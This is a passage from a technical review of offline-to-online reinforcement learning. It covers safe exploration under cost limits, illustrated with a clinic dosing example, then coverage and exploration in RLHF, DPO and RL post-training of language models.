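The adaptive method works in rounds of 20,000 steps, half for fine-tuning one policy and half for testing it. After each round, it forecasts a range for how good that policy could become with the remaining budget and takes the optimistic end. It switches to another candidate if that one looks more promising.

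Most of the gain comes from testing. Offline estimates were so unreliable that fine-tuning the policy they ranked highest often improved the wrong policy, or even made it worse. On one walking task with partly expert data, the top-ranked policy's score fell from 22.7 to 6.1 during fine-tuning, although equal testing of the candidates turned up one that scored 100 without any. Fine-tuning mattered more where every candidate was weak. With data from random play on the hopping robot, the best pretrained policy scored 3.8 and the adaptive method reached 62.1.

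*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to a budget of a million steps and a wider range of tasks, and uses only a fifth of each round for testing. The method scored 82.3 on average, against 64.3 for fine-tuning one randomly chosen policy and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally among the candidates. It had more trouble with a swimming robot and a four-legged one, whose policies did not improve for a long time. In such cases the forecasts provide no basis for staying with any candidate, and the method may use up its budget switching between them.

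Selection reduces avoidable exploration because fewer trials go to policies that are bad or getting worse, but it doesn't direct any trials to a coverage gap. All 16 candidates learn from the same records, so if pessimism keeps them all away from the high dose for type B patients, the best one will avoid it too. The scores also measure only the policy chosen at the end. If each step were a daily dose, the smaller budget would cover 16,000 ten-day treatments, half of them given only to evaluate the policies, and the table would leave out the harm to patients assigned to the worst candidates.

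## Learning online under safety limits

Reward alone protects people poorly, because good results elsewhere can outweigh harm. If a day in the safe range earns the clinic's program one point and a serious bleed simply earns none, a dose that causes occasional bleeds can still have the highest average. Researchers therefore often count harm separately, in a *constrained Markov decision process*:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_h r_h\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_h c_h\right] \le d$$

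Here $c_h$ is the safety cost on day $h$ and $d$ is the limit. With a cost of 1 for a serious bleed and a limit of 0.02, the best policy earns the most reward of those that cause at most two serious bleeds per 100 patients. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that separating safety costs from reward keeps a program from scoring well through harmful behaviour.

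However, the limit applies to an average, so if type A patients never bled, a policy could cause bleeds in 40 per cent of type B patients and still stay within it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* also defines a stricter condition that every state has to meet.

The part of the learning process that the limit covers matters just as much. A limit on the final policy does not cover patients treated while the program is still learning. A limit on the average during learning would allow 20 bleeds among 1,000 patients, even if all 20 happened in the first 100. A limit on every episode keeps each policy's expected risk at or below 2 per cent from the first patient onwards. A limit on every step forbids any visit to an unsafe state, which is rarely achievable when outcomes involve chance.

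Many standard algorithms aim only at the final policy. They maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost, and adjust the weight $\lambda$ as they go:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\right),$$

where $C$ is the cost measured most recently and $\eta$ a step size. The weight rises only when the cost is already above the limit, so some patients have to come to harm before the program becomes more careful. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, ran such an algorithm from scratch on a simulated task with a limit of 20. Its average cost was 75 after 300 episodes and 6 after 1,500. The finished policy meets the limit comfortably, but the early ones were far above it.

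*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system pretrained on records must still meet the same safety requirements as any online controller once its policy starts collecting new data.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use recorded violations to make a robot careful before its first trial. They train a *safety critic*, which estimates the risk of a future violation much as an ordinary critic estimates future reward:

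$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

The cost $c$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to violations further ahead. A task policy, trained only to maximize reward, proposes each action. If the safety critic estimates that the action's risk exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower the risk acts instead. The task policy then learns from the result as if its own proposed action had produced it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

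Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks, including mazes and pulling one block out of a group without toppling the others, and on a surgical robot that had to bring its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. In simulation, it was compared with an unconstrained learner and five earlier safe methods, most of which used the same pretrained safety critic to train a single policy for both reward and safety. It achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the best of them. On the surgical robot, where it was compared with only two other methods, it achieved three times as many. In most simulated tasks, it also reached a higher reward sooner, counting only episodes without a violation.

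Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations happened. The ranges below cover two versions of the method.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy already active |
|---|---|
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95–98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving obstacle | 27–55% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 58–72% |
| Surgical robot (one version) | 0% |

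In the first two tasks, the safety critic had nearly always triggered a handover to the recovery policy before a violation, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent it. Some of these handovers probably came too late. In the maze, $\gamma$ was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so even a collision that was sure to happen triggered a handover only when it was at most two steps away, since its discounted value is 0.25 at two steps and 0.125 at three. On the surgical robot, the safety critic missed every violation.

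The robots learned to avoid violations from examples that people had deliberately produced. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues repeatedly steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. The comparison does not count these violations, although a supervised collision may do less damage than an unplanned one. In the block task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on deliberate violations. Freezing the safety critic and recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance far less.

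#### Predicting failures on a real arm

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to a robot that starts with a pretrained task policy. A learned model simulates the next few steps and predicts whether they will include a failure that would require a person to intervene, such as a broken object or a ball out of reach. If so, a recovery policy takes over, using what it has learned from demonstrations of escaping near-failures. The model and the recovery policy stay fixed during fine-tuning, partly because there are too few failures to retrain the recovery policy.

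*Failure-Aware RL* builds on Uni-O4, a fine-tuning method that does nothing to avoid failures, and uses it as the baseline. In four simulated tasks, *Failure-Aware RL* had 43.6 per cent fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4 on average over a million steps, with a similar or higher final reward, but many episodes still failed. The last column shows the results when a simple safety critic of the Recovery RL type replaced the predictive model.

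| Task | Failed episodes | With a Recovery RL critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck inside a boundary | 951 | 1,251 |
| Football inside a boundary | 879 | 1,687 |
| Pushing a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

Three standard safe RL algorithms performed poorly when they started from the same pretrained policy. On the first task, the best of them ended with a reward of 421, compared with 4,594 for *Failure-Aware RL*.

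The method reduced failures by 73.1 per cent on a real robot arm that practised three tasks for 50 episodes each. Its final reward was close to Uni-O4's on two tasks. On the third, which involved a moving obstacle, it reached 385 against Uni-O4's 308, but it also started from a better policy (321 against 263). The failure figures are totals for all of training, so they don't show whether the failures came early or late.

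These counts also omit the failures used for preparation. In simulation, Li and colleagues added noise to the pretrained policy to make it fail and recorded 20,000 to 200,000 transitions, chosen to resemble the failures expected during fine-tuning. For each task on the real arm, a person spent 10 to 20 minutes steering it into failures. Causing failures in advance is reasonable when a robot is pushing a block across a table, but it makes the test easier for the failure predictor, which has already seen the kinds of failure it is tested on.

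### Fine-tuning with a pretrained cost critic

A learner that brings a pretrained cost critic online can also be too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that policies from safe offline training often did not move away from their existing behavior. Most steps in the usual datasets have zero cost, so the cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions. Safe offline methods also deliberately raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. The learner therefore stays among the recorded actions, even when much better ones would be within the limit.

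The cost critic can also be wrong about actions in the recorded data. In a simulated driving task, its estimates for recorded states and actions had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the real costs, so they tended to be lower for the more harmful actions.

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, first retrains both critics on the old data without the pessimistic penalties, to estimate the pretrained policy's actual reward and cost. In the driving task, this raised the correlation to 0.49 for recorded states and actions, but only to 0.13 for randomly chosen ones. Marvel then fine-tunes the policy with a controller that adjusts the weight $\lambda$ based on the size and duration of the excess cost and how fast the cost is rising. The weight from offline training does not indicate what online learning needs. In one task, it ended near 1,500 offline, whereas online learning needed about 0.65.

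For that task, with a limit of 20, the results were as follows.

| Method | Reward / cost after 300 episodes | After 1,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, unchanged | 166 / 11.0 | 166 / 11.0 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 |
| Learning from scratch | 171 / 88.9 | 242 / 10.9 |
| Frozen policy plus a new one | 0 / 119.7 | −4 / 39.9 |
| Marvel | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |

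Marvel improves quickly because its retrained critics steer it away from the recorded actions. Its violations also tend to occur during this early period, since the cost can spike at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brings it down. The average cost then settles just below the limit, which satisfies the constraint, but the cost per episode still rises from 11.0 to 19.8. If causing more harm increases reward, a learner is likely to use nearly all of the limit it is given.

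#### Keeping the old policy in play

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated reward minus estimated cost. The old policy can control the robot early on, and the new one acts more often as its proposals improve. During offline training, FOSP treats safety as a hard constraint. Where the policy can avoid violations altogether, it is trained to maximise reward only among behaviours that do so. Elsewhere, it is trained to return to safety at the lowest cost.

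The simulated tests used five navigation tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. The dataset contained equal numbers of episodes from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Averages over the five tasks, before and after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, were:

| Method | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 11.1 | 16.2 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| Recovery RL | 3.3 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 0.9 |
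| SafeDreamer | 6.7 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 175.8 | 169.5 |

SafeDreamer is the safe counterpart of DreamerV3, which has no safety limit. All three safe methods had a much higher cost per episode before fine-tuning than after, which suggests that most violations came early, before online experience had corrected the offline policy.

The frozen policy alone doesn't provide this safety. In the fourth row of Chen and colleagues' results, an adapted version of policy expansion, the technique that FOSP extends, had a cost six times the limit after 300 episodes. The tasks differ from FOSP's, but FOSP's cost estimates and learned model of the environment probably account for much of its safety.

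### Saving up a margin before exploring

None of these experiments guarantees anything about the next trial. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, asked what a guarantee would cost in the simplest case, with one decision per round and a default action whose average reward $\mu_0$ is known. After every round $t$, the learner's total expected reward must be at least a share $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned:

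$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the action chosen in round $s$. Safe policy improvement gives a similar promise about a finished policy. This one has to hold throughout learning.

Suppose the low dose earns 0.70 points on average and the clinic accepts a shortfall of 10 per cent. Each low dose then adds 0.07 points to the clinic's margin. An untried high dose might earn nothing, which would use up 0.63 points of that margin. The clinic must therefore give nine low doses before it can try the high dose on the tenth patient. If it learned nothing from the results, 25 high doses would require 225 low ones.

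But the results do help. If the first 25 high doses average 0.60, the interval from the first section puts the true average above 0.33. Each high dose then counts as a loss of at most 0.30, and the clinic needs only four or five low doses for each further trial. (Wu and colleagues use wider intervals, because theirs have to hold in every round, so the real algorithm would relax more slowly.)

Conservative UCB follows an ordinary optimistic learner as long as a pessimistic estimate of the margin stays above zero, and otherwise takes the default action. A simpler approach would build up the whole margin before exploring. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, a 10 per cent allowance and a default worth 0.5, that would take about 4,000 rounds of the default action, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas Conservative UCB can start exploring after nine rounds.

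With $K$ alternatives, $n$ rounds and a logarithmic factor $L$, its regret is on the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The first term is what an unconstrained learner would lose anyway. The second is the extra loss caused by the safety condition. It doubles if the clinic halves its allowance but barely grows with the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm must lose on the order of $K/\alpha\mu_0$ in the worst case, even if the condition has to hold only at the end. In their simulations with a 10 per cent allowance, the conservative learner eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained one.

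This result is attractive to a company that wants to protect its revenue, which was the example Wu and colleagues had in mind. On a hospital ward, the margin protects the average outcome but not the individual patient who receives the high dose, because good outcomes for nine other patients can offset a bad one in the average.

Longer treatments also make it harder to compare the learner's reward with the baseline's. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), no learner can always keep its collected reward at or above the baseline's. Returning to the baseline may not restore the margin immediately. If an experimental dose on day three has upset a patient's clotting, the doctor's usual treatment on day four starts from a worse state than usual.

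### Guarantees and the safe policy behind them

For longer problems, Wendl and colleagues prove that their algorithm, SOOPER, limits the expected safety cost in every episode of learning. SOOPER starts with a *safe prior policy*, a cautious policy that can come from offline data or a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then followed the prior policy. If the sum is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts. With a limit of 2 and a cost of 0.5 so far, SOOPER would accept an action with an estimated further cost of 1.2 but not one with an estimate of 1.6.

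SOOPER computes the pessimistic estimate using a model learned from its data. It adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty to each step's predicted cost, so unfamiliar actions have a higher estimated cost. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the learner can explore further. The learner explores more boldly inside the model, where violations do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would have had to take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the return that policy would get. This rewards the learner for finding behaviour that outperforms the prior policy without triggering a takeover.

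With high probability, SOOPER meets the safety limit in every episode, and Wendl and colleagues also bound its regret. Some earlier safe algorithms guaranteed a good final policy but allowed arbitrarily poor performance during learning. SOOPER outperformed existing methods in simulation, and hardware tests supported the theory.

The guarantee requires the prior policy to meet the limit under every model consistent with the initial data. From every state, the prior policy must also cause no more harm than the best policy that respects the limit. In the clinic, the doctors' usual treatment would have to limit the damage after a high dose at least as well as that best policy could. The doctors never gave type B patients the high dose, so their records can't show whether the usual treatment would do so.

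The proof also assumes that small changes in state and action have limited, known effects, and that the system's true behavior falls within the model's stated uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues describe two earlier guarantees with different requirements. One needed a manual reset after each step, and the other needed an emergency stop that could halt the system in any state. Such a stop is often possible for a robot arm on a bench, but not for a patient who has already swallowed a tablet.

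### Harm that cannot be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, argues that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Most online algorithms try essentially every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which makes sense only if the learner survives each attempt. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and studies conditions under which a learner can provably avoid one.

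Trial and error is badly suited to such cases. If each trial carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, 1,000 trials have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe. If the risk is in fact one in a thousand, that test has a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A margin saved up from earlier good outcomes doesn't help, because it can't reverse a death.

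Plaut, Zhu and Russell propose letting the learner ask a designated supervisor for help, which they consider critical for high-stakes applications. A supervisor who knows about a hazard can describe it to the learner without anyone having to be harmed. This works only if the learner recognizes that it needs help and the supervisor knows the answer. The surgical robot's safety critic missed every violation, so it would never have prompted a request for help beforehand. The clinic's doctors have never seen what the high dose does to type B patients.

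### A safety cost with the same gaps

A safety cost learned from the same records as the policy lacks data on the same cases. The clinic's log contains no bleeds, so nothing in it would make Recovery RL hand over control before a type B patient received the high dose, or raise Marvel's $\lambda$ before the first patients bled.

In experiments with FOSP, Cao and colleagues varied the mix of safe and unsafe data in their dataset. Mostly safe data produced an aggressive policy that earned high rewards but often violated the safety limits, while mostly unsafe data produced a policy too cautious to explore. They attribute both results to the learned model, which predicted costs badly when either kind of data dominated.

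A further test of FOSP used a real robot arm, with obstacles and targets that weren't in the offline data. Over 20 attempts at each of three tasks, the arm violated its safety constraint 50 to 60 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 40 to 45 per cent during it and 20 to 30 per cent afterwards. The success rate rose from between 20 and 40 per cent to between 50 and 65 per cent. Offline training helped somewhat with the new obstacles, and online practice improved the policy further. Still, the finished policy broke the constraint in about one attempt in four, far from the near-zero safety costs in simulation.

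In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present an offline method that predicts the remaining cost of an episode to filter out unsafe actions. They acknowledge that the method needs recorded episodes with different total costs, and that it may be no different from imitation if every episode is free of cost and the limit is zero.

*Recovery RL* and *Failure-Aware RL* met this requirement by causing violations deliberately, which is acceptable when a robot is only moving a few blocks. Where deliberate violations are unacceptable, the learner can treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe, but this leads to the excessive caution that Chen and colleagues observed.

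SOOPER's approach lies in between, because each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar actions and lets the learner go slightly further. It suits harms that build up gradually. If the risk of bleeding rises smoothly with the dose, the clinic can raise the dose in small steps and stop when the clotting tests begin to worsen. The clinic gets no such warning from lower doses if the risk jumps at some threshold or the tablets come in only two strengths.

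## Coverage and exploration in language models and agents

A company training a language model can let it attempt the same problem a thousand times, and a failed attempt usually wastes only computing time. Exploration is therefore much safer than on a hospital ward, but rewards still can't reinforce a response the model never produces.

The parts of hybrid learning have close counterparts in language model training. A developer first trains a *base model* to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and often fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The resulting model is the reference policy. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action. In the online phase, the model generates its own responses and receives rewards from an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests, or from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

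The offline data consist of preference records and pretraining text. Each preference record contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. Pretraining text has no rewards, so it is closer to a set of demonstrations. Reinforcement learning usually runs without this text, which makes it a form of offline-to-online fine-tuning. But the developer still has the base model and can sample new responses from it at any time.

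### Preference records and the responses they leave out

Developers use preference records in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the records, then improves the language model using scores for its own responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model to the recorded choices directly, without a reward model or new responses. Both aim to maximise

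$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r$ the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own responses, and it is infinite if the new model ever gives a response that the reference model never gives. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

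Because of this shared goal, some early work treated the two methods as equivalent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that they need different coverage. (Song also led the work on Hy-Q.) Both of their coverage conditions limit the ratio

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

*Global coverage* requires this limit to hold for every policy $\pi$, while *local coverage* requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The ratio is concentrability with the reference model in place of the dataset.

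Suppose that a patient asks a chatbot what to do about a missed blood-thinner tablet, and that people who compared the reference model's two usual answers liked them equally.

| Response | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it later today | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Call the clinic | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Take a double dose tomorrow | 0% | 0% | 90% |

DPO's training loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of one response in a recorded pair relative to the other. Models A and B both keep the first two responses equally likely, so they have the same loss, and the records give no reason to prefer A. Their values of the objective $J$ differ sharply, because B's KL divergence is infinite. An online learner would discover this by sampling from B, because nine in ten of the sampled responses would be ones the reference model never gives.

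Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the covered responses well and still have a $J$ of minus infinity. With global coverage, its shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its learned rewards. In practice, language models give almost every response a nonzero probability, so $C$ is finite, but if the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a billion, $C$ is at least a billion.

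RLHF has a bound of the same form with the smaller, local $C$. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model scores at least $-R$ on the RLHF objective, and any other policy scores at most $R$ minus its KL penalty. The best policy under the reward model therefore has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, and coverage beyond that distance doesn't matter. The guarantee is still loose, because with $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 20, which allows training to make a single response nearly 500 million times as likely as before.

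The online phase of RLHF adds no new human judgements if the reward model stays fixed. It shows which responses the model now gives, but not whether people would like them. It can therefore keep the model away from responses that the preference data don't cover, but it can't extend that coverage. Song and colleagues used this idea in HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on the recorded preferences with DPO and uses new, unscored responses only to compute the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Standard RLHF still had a higher win rate.

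Offline training can sometimes find a good response that the records lack. Song and colleagues give an example in which two features describe three responses, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. Only the first two are in the records. If people prefer the second to the first, DPO shifts weight towards the second feature, which makes the third response more likely and both recorded responses less likely. This is an improvement if the third response is best; otherwise, the error is the same one a clinic makes when it assumes that the effects of dose and kidney function are additive.

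### How the base model limits the search

For tasks with an automatic checker, the developer can get a reliable reward for any response, but producing a response worth checking is difficult. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the rewards requested separately from the responses sampled. Their coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is the same coverage ratio for a single policy, the one that maximises $J$. It is roughly the number of responses one must sample from the base model to get a good one by chance.

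An optimistic learner can avoid paying this price in rewards. With $d$ features, an existing method called XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rewards however poor the coverage is. But nobody knows how to run it efficiently, and Foster and colleagues prove that the cost has to appear somewhere. Any learner that doesn't score a large share of all possible responses must, in the worst case, sample at least on the order of

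$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

responses, apart from details in the exponent. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The second expression is a ceiling on $C_{\text{cov}}$, since the KL penalty prevents the optimal policy from favouring any response by more than this factor.

In the proof, only one of many responses is good. The learner can find it either by searching through the possible settings of the model, whose number grows exponentially with $d$, or by sampling from the base model until the response appears. Optimism encourages the learner to look for unfamiliar responses but doesn't give it a way to generate the right one.

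The SpannerSampling algorithm keeps both the number of rewards it requests and the amount of sampling close to the minimum. Of the two, only the amount of sampling grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$. The algorithm first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. It then favours responses with high estimated rewards, but ignores the estimate where the scored pairs provide too little support. These results apply to a simplified model, roughly a network in which training changes only the last layer. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea for real networks, using a model's internal representations to choose varied responses.

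The theoretical guarantees improve if the learner can explore word by word. If a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts, although the coverage ratio at each step is only 1.1. Foster and colleagues show that when a learner can restart from partial responses, the work it must do can depend on coverage at each step rather than on coverage of the whole response, provided that a model writing one word at a time can represent the optimal policy.

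Later work has extended this to pretraining. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage of good responses is necessary and sufficient for later training, or for picking the best of many samples, to succeed. How well a model predicts the next word on average, the usual measure of pretraining progress, can be a poor guide to coverage. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) points out that these limits assume a learner that can only sample from the model, and that the kind of access it has matters too.

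Training can fail entirely when a model rarely produces the rewarded output at the start. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular target string. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so reliably after a plateau of 40 training steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned to.

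The standard training algorithm, GRPO, makes such failures likely. It draws a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an *advantage*,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If every response fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training. In a group of eight, a model with a 3.5 per cent success rate has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one success, and a model with a 0.5 per cent rate has about a 4 per cent chance.

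### Whether reinforcement learning finds anything new

If the base model's coverage limits the search this strictly, reinforcement learning might only make existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

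The reversal doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current training makes a model more efficient but narrows what it can solve, whereas training it to copy a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns.

The claim that a base model "cannot" solve a problem always depends on the number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model gives every finite response some probability. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The study therefore used up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks and compared the solved problems one by one. On a graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on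 the first attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but the base and trained models both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On another puzzle, the trained model scored 28 per cent on the first attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model reached only 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

Trained models score higher partly because they finish more of their answers within the length limit. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. When the limit was tight, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from how often the model finished its answer. When the limit was loose enough, the main gain was in reliability. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems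 that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5 per cent of these successes held up.

Length limits also affect pass@k. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), training lowered a small model's pass@256 from 51.2 to 48.3 per cent but slightly raised a larger model's. The share of the larger model's responses that hit the length limit fell from 21.6 per cent before training to 1.2 per cent after.

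Newer experiments have found clear exceptions, mostly outside standard mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches, the second using terms found in the first. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The table shows how many problems only one version of each model solved.

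| Study and task | Problems | Attempts | Only after training | Only before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, mixed reasoning | 3,404 | 1,024–16,384 | 48 | 175 |
| Zhai and colleagues, mathematics without tools | 100 | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Zhai and colleagues, searches in sequence | 100 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| *AuXSpec*, program specifications | about 300 | 256 | 33 | 1 |

The 5-to-1 result could easily be chance. Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the reinforcement-learned model with one that imitated expert searches on the same 200 training questions. The reinforcement-learned model solved nine sequential questions that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. The 33-to-1 result is too lopsided to be chance, although the gap was still narrowing between 128 and 256 attempts.

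Other work suggests the same. After three rounds of training, the search agent in *KARL* (2026) did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, though in the reversals that Yue and colleagues found, the base model often needed many more than 16 attempts to overtake the trained one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a controlled setting with 80 held-out problems that required shortcuts. On the harder ones, the base model found almost no complete solutions in 1,024 attempts, whereas the trained model reliably solved them within 16. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems that the starting model never solved. Training on them produced almost no reward for a long period, and then accuracy rose abruptly to near-perfect.

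#### Why both results can be right

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple account of when each side wins. It treats training as restricting the base model to a set of strategies $S$ that earned rewards. If the strategies in $M$ solve a new problem, the trained model's success rate is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability under the base model. Suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C in 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent of attempts, and training keeps only C. If a new problem requires C, the trained model solves it every time, while the base model has a 23 per cent chance in 256 attempts. If the problem requires B, the base model almost certainly finds the answer and the trained model never does.

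Training can also move the limit, because learning to solve one problem may make a slightly harder one solvable. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the base model's pass@k generally predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

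The evidence suggests that on standard mathematics problems, training mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and loses some rare ones. Training can also reach solutions that the base model would miss in hundreds of attempts, on tasks that pretraining covered less well. Most of these experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

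### Starting from part of a solution

When a model never solves a problem, the developer can give it the beginning of a stored solution, called a prefix, and let it finish. This is easier with text than with patients, because a program can restart from any partial response but a hospital can't create a patient who is already on the fourth day of treatment. In the 100-step example, a model that starts halfway succeeds about once in 194 attempts instead of once in 38,000. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average reward on hard mathematics problems rose from 0.091 without a prefix to 0.790 with the longest one.

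*POPE* (2026) uses the openings of human-written solutions in this way. Training on the full solutions instead worked badly, because the model memorised them and varied its responses too little to explore. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes prefixes from correct solutions saved from earlier computation and adds them to problems to make them easier. It trains on a mix of these easier versions and the original problems, and rewards only what the model writes itself. The improvement carries over to the problems without a prefix. Both methods use offline data to choose where exploration starts, whereas Hy-Q and RLPD train on the recorded steps themselves.

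A few complete solutions can also help if the developer chooses the problems carefully. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first had the model attempt every problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

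Yang found less benefit from help during training. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, supplying the physical set-up of problems the model almost never solved was not clearly better than plain reinforcement learning on new problems. Two published models trained with hints or similar help gained at most 1.8 points on problems their starting models had failed. Such help seems to work only if the model later produces the missing step by itself.

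### Where the trials take place

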